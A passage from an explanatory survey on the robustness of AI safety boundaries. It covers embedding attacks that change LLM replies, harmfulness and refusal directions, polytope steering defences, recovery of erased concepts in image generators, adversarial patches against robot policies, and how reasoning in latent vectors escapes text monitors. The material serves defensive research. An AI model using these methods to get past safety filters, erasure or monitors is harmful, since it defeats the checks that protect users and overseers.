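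This is not a clean case of the contrast between a gradient and random noise, because the estimated direction comes from only eight random probes in a space of about 580,000 coordinates. Even if the score were perfectly linear, the estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.004 with the true gradient, so the step is almost perpendicular to it. Saglam and Kalogerias found that the number of probes made little difference for Llama 3.1, and concluded that the direction need not be precise. Another possibility is that almost any small change produces a different reply, and the loop continues until the classifier passes one. RESTA doesn't rule this out, since it keeps the majority's reply rather than the safest. Testing random steps of the same length with the same stopping rule would settle the question.

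On either reading, the replies changed while every token stayed the same, so a filter that checks only the text of the prompt would find no difference.

Saglam and Kalogerias also ran the method in reverse, to raise the harm score, and got no meaningfully harmful replies. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training surrounds ordinary prompts with a broad region of refusal. The evidence is weak because most replies start with scores near zero, so the differences between the eight copies are mostly noise and the estimate gives no useful direction. As with image classifiers, a failed search puts only an upper limit on robustness, and random probes are a poor way to find a narrow weak direction.

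### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

A language model seems to have at least two learned safety boundaries, and where they lie inside the model matters if small movements in these spaces change a reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the internal vectors at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it.

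At each position, they averaged the vectors of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered were closer to the harmful average, and the harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the formatting markers, the reverse was true, so the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused or answered.

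The difference between the two averages gives a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, which is low but still about six times the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Adding either direction to the vectors of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal.

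To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues described requests to models and asked whether each could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction began to change these answers to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No", which is itself a kind of refusal. The harmfulness direction therefore changes how the model classifies a request, while the refusal direction mainly produces the words of a refusal.

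So a model can answer a request that it internally represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a filter from the harmfulness signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe prompts. On harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, the filter was right 78.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, against 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard. On harmful requests that the chat models had wrongly answered, the filter did better than Llama Guard for the two Llama models but slightly worse for Qwen2 (54.6% against 59.4%). Training a model further on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests made it accept new harmful requests but hardly changed its harmfulness signal.

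### Does a model refuse harmless prompts because they lie near the boundary?

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* examines 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals and finds that many lie near the border between clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts. One such prompt, which a Llama 2 model and a DeepSeek model both refused, asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the person's rights. The prompts' positions varied between models, and between English and Chinese. In a larger collection of 80,000 prompts said to provoke refusals, many lay among the ordinary harmless ones, and models rarely refused those.

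Position and refusal are clearly correlated, but it's less clear which explains the other. The paper measures the vector at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal rather than harmfulness. A prompt may lie near the border there because the model is already about to refuse it. At the end of the request itself, the wrongly refused prompts Zhao and colleagues studied were on the harmless side. The plots also show only two of the thousands of dimensions, so prompts that look close together may be far apart.

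The border is useful in practice even if it isn't the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* computes the direction from harmful prompts to wrongly refused ones and uses it to find new prompts that a model is likely to refuse wrongly, which avoids running every candidate through many models. The resulting test, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages.

### Margins from layer to layer

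A language model computes a new vector at every layer, so a prompt has a whole series of positions relative to a safety boundary. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured these series in nine models, from about 1 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts from seven safety benchmarks. At each layer they computed three margins:

- the prompt's distance from the average unsafe prompt minus its distance from the average safe one;
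- the same comparison with its eight nearest neighbours of each kind;
- its score under a linear boundary fitted to that layer.

They then tested which aspect of the series best separates safe from unsafe prompts, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Summaries of position alone, such as the final margin or the share of layers on the unsafe side, scored 0.954. Movement toward the unsafe side between layers scored 0.900, and the shape of the path scored 0.851. All three together scored 0.955. An unsafe prompt therefore typically stays on the unsafe side through many layers rather than crossing over at some point.

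The fitted linear boundaries separated safe from unsafe prompts sharply on the benchmarks used to fit them, but much less sharply on others. When Sim and Park held out one benchmark at a time, the separation on it was 43% of that on the other six, and 31% for the three hardest benchmarks. The class averages separated the training prompts less than half as well as the fitted boundaries did, but kept nearly all of that separation on the hard benchmarks. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts, the full method caught 75% of unsafe prompts in the ordinary test and 29% on the hard held-out benchmarks. Using only distances to the class averages raised the 29% to 37.5%.

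These margins describe boundaries that researchers fitted to the model's vectors. The model doesn't necessarily use the same boundaries to generate its reply, so a large margin doesn't show that changing the reply requires a large perturbation.

### A safe region with flat sides

Some researchers go further and enforce a fitted boundary while the model writes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region as a polytope, a shape enclosed by flat sides called facets. If f is the vector of features computed from one of the model's layers, it lies in the safe region when

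φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every facet k,

where φₖ gives the direction that facet k faces and ξₖ its position. The toy classifier's rule, 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 12, would be a polytope with a single facet. If we add the facet x₁ ≤ 3, the point (3.5, 0) satisfies the first condition but breaks the second, and moving it to (3, 0) makes it safe again.

The training data are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". Training places safe examples inside all the facets and each unsafe example outside at least one, with a margin. During generation, the method checks the vector at a chosen layer before each new token. If the vector lies outside the polytope, the method looks for the smallest change that brings it inside, and the model continues from the changed vector.

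A small extra layer, the concept encoder, first turns the model's vector into features of which only a few are active at a time. This is meant to reduce the overlap between features that superposition produces. Adding the encoder cut the average success rate of attacks on Ministral-8B from 51.5% to 1.7%. It also made the facets more specialised, even though the method was given no categories of harm. One facet responded mostly to mentions of kidnapping and another to bullying.

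Chen and colleagues trained the polytope for each model on examples from the three most effective attack methods, then tested it against nine. The average attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama 2 7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. For Llama 2, 20 facets were enough for a near-perfect defence, while the other two models improved with up to about 30 facets. Many facets never became active.

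An ordinary neural classifier of the same size labelled test examples more accurately than the polytope (for Llama 2, 97.3% against 91.2%) but worked less well for steering. Classification requires only correct labels, whereas steering also requires a boundary that indicates the direction back to safe replies.

Under many attacks, the steered models, especially Ministral-8B, produced incoherent text. Such text lowers the attack success rate because it isn't harmful, but it isn't a useful reply either. Using a polytope also requires the strong assumption that any point between two safe points is safe, so the region can't exclude a small unsafe pocket surrounded by safe points. Because training finds the facets from examples, they give no guarantee about inputs unlike those examples.

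### Can someone who only types get to the same place?

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations, as Zhao and colleagues did. Adding a small vector can turn refusal on or off. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that this doesn't imply that some slightly different prompt would do the same.

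Their argument starts from the mismatch between text and vectors. As *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes, a fixed vocabulary and prompt length allow only finitely many prompts, while the internal states lie in a continuous space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost surely lead to different states. The states that text can produce are therefore separate points, each belonging to one prompt, with gaps in between. Mishra and colleagues prove three results about steering:

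1. A random steering vector moves a state onto one that some prompt produces with probability zero.
2. The same holds for vectors computed as the difference between two averages, the usual method.
3. If someone chooses a vector so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched three open models for prompts that would match the steered states. The prompts they found did not match those states or lead to the steered replies.

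The theorems concern only exact matches, but an attacker doesn't need one. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a ten-digit decimal, but it is always extremely close to one. If a prompt produced a state close enough to a steered one, the reply might well be the same. The nearest states Mishra and colleagues found in their experiments were still far from the steered ones, but nobody can search every prompt.

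A rough count suggests that text can't come close to every state. Suppose every point in a 4,096-dimensional ball must be within some fraction δ of the ball's radius from the state of a 20-token prompt. Each prompt covers at most a share δ⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the volume, and there are 2³⁴⁰ prompts, so δ must be at least 2^(−340/4096), or 0.94. This is hardly better than the coverage from a single point at the ball's centre. To get within a tenth of the radius everywhere, prompts would need at least about 800 tokens, and more in practice, since real prompts don't spread their states evenly.

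Steered states, however, start from a real prompt and move in a direction computed from other real prompts, so they may lie where states produced by text are relatively dense. An attacker also only needs text that gets a similar reply, even if it produces a different state. Ordinary text can cross the learned boundary, since the disguised requests in Saglam and Kalogerias' tests were all text and got flagged replies from every model.

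So we can't tell from closeness in activation space how close the boundary is for someone who can only type. A short step between two states may not correspond to any prompt, and changing one word can move the state a long way. Mishra and colleagues recommend testing the two kinds of access separately.

### Who can send continuous inputs?

Only people who run a model themselves can feed it embeddings directly. Saglam and Kalogerias list this as a limitation of their defence, which works with any open-weight model but not through an interface that hides the embeddings.

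Many hosted models also accept images and audio, which again give attackers a way to change the model's input vectors gradually. In a common design, an encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and the language model processes these vectors in the same sequence as the text embeddings. A slight change to the pixels moves the vectors slightly. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture may shift by up to 8 brightness levels either way, each value has 17 possible settings. Together they give an attacker about 615,000 bits of choice, all within changes that people would hardly notice. A sound recording similarly has thousands of adjustable values per second.

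As with embeddings, the count does not measure how much of this choice is useful. The sender can reach only the vectors that the encoder can produce, and the service may resize or compress the file first. Without the weights, the sender also faces the usual difficulties of a black-box attacker. Some designs turn pictures into discrete codes before the language model processes them, which removes the smallest steps. Developers can also train a model on perturbed embeddings. A model that reasons in latent vectors instead of words produces its own continuous inputs, because it feeds each vector back into itself.

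Researchers have used both embeddings and media files as continuous inputs to get answers that safety training was supposed to prevent. These inputs seem to transfer less reliably between language models than perturbed photographs do between image classifiers, and they seem to transfer mostly between closely related models.

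## What happens when the output is continuous too?

Changing one word can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one, but pictures and robot movements can change gradually. Suppose people gave every picture a harm score between 0 and 1, that a small change to a picture changed its score only slightly, and that a generator could turn any of its pictures into any other through a series of small changes. If it turns a picture that scores 0.1 into one that scores 0.9 in 1,000 small steps, the score must cross a threshold of 0.5 somewhere on the way, so two consecutive pictures lie on opposite sides of it although they look almost identical. This is the intermediate value theorem, and it applies to any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, even one that perfectly matches human judgement.

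So a true safety boundary on graded outputs always has hard cases. Mistakes about them do little damage, because a picture that scores 0.501 is hardly worse than one that scores 0.499. A filter can also leave room for error. If its estimate is never off by more than 0.05, blocking everything it scores above 0.45 stops every picture whose true score is above 0.5, but it may also block acceptable pictures with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5. This only works if the error stays small, and an adversarial perturbation can make the filter's estimate badly wrong while the true score barely changes.

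The argument doesn't show that typical outputs are near the line. If harm changes gradually, outputs with low scores must be some distance from it. For example, if the score changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, a picture that scores 0.1 is at least 2 units from any picture that scores 0.5. A generator whose outputs nearly all score below 0.1 would rarely produce a hard case, even though hard cases exist. To conclude that most outputs have an unsafe neighbour, we need a further assumption, such as the smooth-generator theorem's assumption that the latent vectors are Gaussian and high-dimensional.

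The premises can also fail. A picture of a password is harmful only if every character is right, so the harm jumps when the last wrong character becomes right. If a generator's outputs form separate groups, small steps may not lead from one group to another.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

The smooth-generator theorem would not apply to a generator with no unsafe outputs. Concept erasure is an attempt to build one by changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. A filter checks the generator's inputs or outputs without changing the generator.

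Most of this research uses diffusion models, which start from a latent vector of random noise and remove the noise in steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise that remains, and the prompt steers this prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give a common training target for erasure. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, the network should now predict

u − η(c − u),

where u is the original network's prediction without a prompt, c is its prediction with the concept's name, and η sets the strength. If one coordinate of the noise is 2 without a prompt and 5 with "airplane", then η = 1 gives a target of 2 − 3 = −1. The word now steers the picture away from airplanes. A second term in the training keeps predictions for unrelated prompts the same.

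*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. ESD retrains the model to steer away from the concept, much as in the formula. UCE edits the layers through which the prompt acts by direct calculation. Receler also trains against prompts optimised to bring the concept back. The erased concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as airplane, cat and truck, and an object detector counted how often they reappeared.

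Besides ordinary and adversarial text prompts, Weng and colleagues used two continuous inputs. The first is a learned embedding, a vector optimised to make the model reproduce the content of a reference picture. The second is an inverted latent, a starting noise vector that they found by running the denoising process backwards from a reference picture. They computed these inputs either on the erased model or on the original model, which an attacker without access to the erased weights would have to use.

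| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

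Without erasure, ordinary prompts produced the concept 96.1% of the time. With inverted latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, all three methods came close to that rate. An empty prompt doesn't name the concept, so an edit that responds to the name has little to act on. Naming the concept in the prompt lowered the rate, but it stayed above 50% for every method.

The inverted latents are a harsh test because each one comes from a picture that already contains the concept, and running the process backwards and then forwards should roughly return that picture. The high rates show that the erased models can still draw the concept, but not that a random latent vector lies a short distance from one that produces it, which is what the smooth-generator theorem is about.

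Weng and colleagues also tested a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. Partway through denoising, it uses the model's attention maps to find the region of the picture most closely linked to the concept, replaces that region with fresh noise, and continues. The rates for the inverted latents in the last row of the table fell to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Someone has to specify which concept to look for, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the repair out.

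### A concept is wider than its name

Li and colleagues argue that erasure often fails because it targets a single word. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions changed clearly for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Their method, AEGIS, searches for an embedding near the centre of the group of related meanings and pushes the model away from it. Using such a target with ESD, without the rest of AEGIS, cut the success rate of one prompt attack from 76.05% to 26.06%.

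The table shows the full method's results for nudity. The three attacks search for prompts that bring the content back. FID is a standard measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and the original model's FID was 16.7.

| Method | P4D attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% | 18.18 |
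| AdvUnlearn | 80.14% | 64.79% | 59.86% | 19.34 |
| Receler | 65.49% | 64.79% | 20.42% | 17.26 |
| SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 |
| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 |

SalUn came fairly close to AEGIS on robustness but badly degraded the model's other images. The comparison may be unfair to AdvUnlearn, because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, while other researchers class AdvUnlearn as a method for the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into vectors.

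Receler's results depend on the concept and the attack. In M-ErasureBench, adversarial prompts for everyday objects succeeded against it 14.8% of the time, but two of the three attacks here succeeded about 65% of the time. Despite resisting adversarial prompts in M-ErasureBench, Receler failed almost completely on inverted latents. The figures for AEGIS come from prompt attacks, so they don't show how AEGIS would handle continuous inputs.

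### Removed or only hidden?

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether brief retraining could restore what erasure had suppressed. They used ten objects, including a church, a French horn and a golf ball. An image classifier recognized the intended object in 74.88% of the original model's pictures. That fell to 0.48% after erasure with ESD, then rose to 76.68% after about 200 steps of fine-tuning with the erasure objective reversed. With UCE, it was 11.24% after erasure and 48.80% after retraining. Retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card for the one concept they timed.

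A quick recovery suggests that the erased model kept much of what it needs to draw the object. But fine-tuning also supplies information, so a model that had never learned the concept might pick it up quickly too. Fine-tuning such a model for comparison would show how much of the recovery comes from what the erased model had kept. Retraining also changes the weights, so these results don't measure how close the concept lies to the erased model's ordinary inputs.

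Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, kept the weights and prompts fixed and changed the activations. They ran the original model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They picked 30 features that distinguished the two prompts in the original model but responded more weakly after erasure. They then added these features at their original strengths to the erased model's activations, using the same change for every test scene.

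Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, of which 67 were suitable for testing. The concept came back in 22 of the 67 under one rule for choosing which layers to change and in 37 under another. Taking the better rule for each combination gives 40, but this requires choosing the rule after seeing the test results. By that count, the concept came back in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and in 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. Changes built from random features rarely had much effect.

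Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had reused some test scenes while developing the method. In a new test with everything fixed in advance, they tried to make a model edited with UCE generate cats again. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (about 15%), against 0 of 48 with random features. The rate for the same combination had been 76% in the exploratory test. Some "recovered" pictures had the texture of cat fur but no cat.

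The added features come from the original model, and they could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They may therefore supply the missing information to the erased model rather than reactivate information it still had. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the erased models retained. So there is good evidence that a model can still be made to produce a concept after erasure, but weaker evidence that the concept remained intact in the model.

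### Smoothing the latent space of an autoencoder

Many diffusion models work in the compressed latent space of an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into a latent vector, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into a picture. A small change to a picture's pixels can move its latent vector a long way, and any edit the diffusion model then makes starts from the wrong vector.

In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to the encoder. For each training picture, they used ten steps of PGD to search for the change of up to 8/255 that most damaged the reconstruction. They then trained the encoder to map the perturbed picture to a latent vector from which the decoder could still rebuild the original. A penalty kept the latent vectors of unperturbed pictures near their old positions, so that existing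 diffusion models would still work with them.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, but here most measures of reconstruction improved slightly. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FID improved from 8.79 to 7.92, while a measure of perceptual difference worsened from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the penalty, FID worsened to 15.46.

The gains on perturbed pictures were much larger. Lee and colleagues compared edits of perturbed photographs with edits of the originals. For perturbations from PhotoGuard, the FID between the two sets of edits fell from 221.1 with the old encoder to 68.42 with the new one. It also fell for MIST and Glaze. People use these three tools to stop others from editing their pictures or copying their style with AI, so an encoder that ignores the perturbations removes that protection. Whether the new encoder improves safety therefore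 depends on who made the perturbation and why.

It also does not change the distance between safe and unsafe outputs. Lee and colleagues trained only the encoder and kept the decoder fixed, so each latent vector still decodes to the same picture, and any two latent vectors that were close still are. The smoother encoder only makes it harder to move a picture's latent vector by changing the picture's pixels.

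### When the output is a movement

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement for a robot. For a typical arm, the output is a short list of numbers that specify how far to move in each direction, how to turn and whether to close the gripper. Some models write these numbers as tokens, but neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring movements, so the output still varies in small steps. A small change in movement can still have a large effect, such as when a cup pushed a centimetre too far falls off the table.

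In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of placing an optimised patch in the camera's view. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. It is plainly visible, so the test differs from one that uses a small, invisible perturbation. They optimised the patch against the model's image encoder alone, without access to the part that chooses movements. They aimed to push the encoder's vectors away from those for the clean image and to disrupt their match with the instruction.

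They ran three models in a simulator on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. These are the average failure rates over the four groups.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA with retrained encoder | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA failed every task with the optimised patch in view. Even a patch of random noise nearly doubled its failures, so part of the damage comes from something unfamiliar being in the picture. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 did better, possibly because they also use a camera on the robot's wrist. The optimised patches tended to look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is in almost every training image.

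As a defence, they retrained OpenVLA's encoder to give patched images the same vectors that the original encoder gave the clean ones, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This removed almost all the harm from random patches and about a third of the failures from optimised ones, but lowered performance without a patch by 1.5 percentage points. Against an earlier attack designed specifically for OpenVLA, the failure rate fell only from 97.4% to 78.3%.

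"Failure" here means that the robot didn't finish its task within a set number of steps. An arm that freezes without hurting anyone therefore counts as a failure, and one that knocks over a glass can still count as a success if it finishes in time. The figures show that the patch disrupts the robot's behaviour, but they don't measure how often that behaviour becomes dangerous.

### How small errors grow

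An image classifier gives one verdict per picture, but a robot acts many times in a row, and each movement changes what it sees next. If an error grows by 10% at each step, then after 50 steps it is

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

times as large. An arm that starts 1 millimetre off course ends up almost 12 centimetres off. If each step also adds a new error of 1 millimetre, the total after 50 steps is (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,164 millimetres, more than a metre.

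A robot that observes its own arm can correct errors before they grow. If each step removes 10% of the error, an initial millimetre shrinks to about 0.005 millimetres after 50 steps. If every step also adds a new millimetre of error, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. The same small disturbance can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the robot's corrections outpace the growth of the error. An adversarial patch that stays in view can add a new error at every step, and it also corrupts the images the robot needs to correct itself.

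Xu and colleagues' results don't clearly show the pattern expected from compounding, in which longer tasks suffer most. With the retrained encoder, the optimised patch raised the failure rate by 42 percentage points in the group of long tasks and by 51 points in a group that varies the goal. The tasks differ in more than length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

### Filters that look ahead

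A safety filter for a robot has to act before the failure. A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. The boundary that matters is therefore between states from which the car can still stop and states from which it can't.

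Reachability analysis computes that boundary. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin for the state s, positive if s is not a failure and negative if it is. For the car, it is the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the robot always takes the safest action:

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) ),

where s′ is the state that follows action a. At 50 metres from the wall, the car can stop with 10 metres to spare, so V = 10. At 30 metres, V is negative. The filter lets the robot's ordinary controller act as long as the next state's value stays above a chosen limit, and otherwise takes the safest action instead. With a limit of 2 metres, the car may drive on until it is about 42 metres from the wall.

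We can write down the state and laws of motion for a car, but doing so is much harder for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed latent safety filters for such tasks. A learned world model compresses camera images into latent vectors and predicts how each action will change them. A classifier trained on examples of failure, such as spilled contents, supplies ℓ, and the filter learns to approximate V in the latent space. The researchers tested the filters in simulation and on a real robot arm.

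Like the room for error in the picture filter, the limit stops the robot some distance before the true boundary. But exact reachability analysis guarantees safety only if the model of the motion is correct, and here the encoder, the predictions, the margin and the value are all learned. A perturbed camera image could make a dangerous state look safe to the filter. Because the filter and the controller both rely on camera images, one patch might disturb both at once.

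### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A language model that reasons step by step normally writes its steps down. For each token it writes, it computes a hidden vector, turns this into a score for every possible token, picks one and feeds that token's embedding back in as the next input. In continuous latent reasoning, the model skips the token and feeds back the hidden vector itself. Hao and colleagues introduced a well-known version, Coconut, in 2024. They trained a model on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with latent ones, until the model did most of its reasoning in vectors and wrote only the answer.

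Choosing a token discards small differences. Suppose the best token's score is 0.8 above the next best. A disturbance that cuts this lead by 0.3 doesn't change the choice, so the next input embedding is also unchanged, although the model's stored activations may still carry traces of the disturbance. A disturbance that cuts the lead by 0.9 changes the token and possibly the rest of the argument. Latent steps don't round off small changes in this way, so each change passes into the next step, where it may grow or shrink as a robot's error does.

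A token also carries only about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold 65,536. The model may use very little of that capacity, but people can't read the vectors as they read written steps. A monitor that checks the reasoning for unsafe content would therefore need another way to interpret them.

Existing models may not depend much on their latent steps, though. Hao and colleagues also trained a version with identical filler tokens in place of the latent vectors. It did about as well as Coconut on tests of logic but clearly worse on school mathematics. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that perturbing Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its answers, while perturbing written steps had much more. Models trained with Coconut's method also tended to exploit shortcuts in biased test questions.

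Perturbing the latent vectors hardly changes an answer that hardly depends on them, so this result doesn't show robustness. A model that used them more heavily could be far more sensitive. Random noise would also be a weak test of such a model, as it is of an image classifier.

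## How far does training on perturbed inputs get?

The most direct remedy for adversarial perturbations is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks, which made it much harder to fool with attacks of that kind. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in 2017, and adversarial training is still the defence researchers study most.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

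minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Here x is an image, y is its label, f_θ is the network and δ is the perturbation. The problem is called minimax because it minimises a maximum.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10 in this way. In outline, one training step works like this:

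1. Take a batch of labelled images and hold the weights fixed.
2. For each image, run ten steps of PGD, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, to find a perturbation that gives a high loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

If the perturbation in step 2 makes the model classify a horse as a deer, step 4 pushes the decision boundary outward, toward the far side of the perturbed image. The next batch needs new attacks because the weight update has moved the boundary.

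For a linear classifier, the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations has an exact formula. Training on it favours a margin that is large compared with the weights, and ordinary training does not produce such a margin. For a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum. If PGD is too weak, the network can lower its training loss through gradient masking instead of moving the decision boundary.

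### Computation and data

If a forward pass through the network is one unit of work, a backward pass takes about one unit to compute only the gradient for the input, and two to compute the gradient for the weights as well. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units. Ten attack steps take 20, and training on both the clean and the perturbed copy of each image takes another 6. The total of 26 is nearly nine times the work of an ordinary step, which matches the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues give.

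Adversarial training also needs far more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add millions of artificial ones from diffusion models. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the mixture of real and artificial images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). These are their results for one vision transformer, with robust accuracy measured under 40 steps of PGD.

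| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. Training a larger transformer five times as long raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.17% to 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%.

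### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If more data and computation keep helping, perhaps scale alone could solve the problem. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, known as scaling laws. One of them is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Worse images raise both B and E. With perfect images, E is 0.48 by this formula and 0.52 by a second one of a different form. The loss here combines clean and adversarial performance, and when Bartoldson and colleagues converted its limit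 into robust accuracy, they got about 90%.

The formulas also show how to divide training computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation should go to a network with roughly three times the parameters, trained on three times the images. The previous record holder had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. The best network from the study reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

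Getting much further by scaling up training alone looks infeasible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024. Their best run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

To check whether the 90% limit came from a flaw in their formulas, they also looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images, and got them all right, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%.

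Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

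The close agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The people tested were a few members of the research team. They did about 25 points better on the same pictures before the attack, which suggests that they misread roughly one in ten even then, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, and attacking a different network would have produced different pictures. It is more certain that a change of 8/255 can sometimes cross the true boundary on such small images. A perfect score on this test would then require giving some images labels that no longer apply, which is the opposite error that Tramèr and colleagues described.

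### The best scores and the accuracy they cost

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the best entry in late 2020 reached 65.87%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* reported that the highest figure on RobustBench was 75.28%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

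*VanillaBench* also compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones. The last column of the table gives the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for robust models whose exact architecture has a published result from ordinary training.

| Test and budget | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Best ordinary model, clean | Average loss, same architecture |
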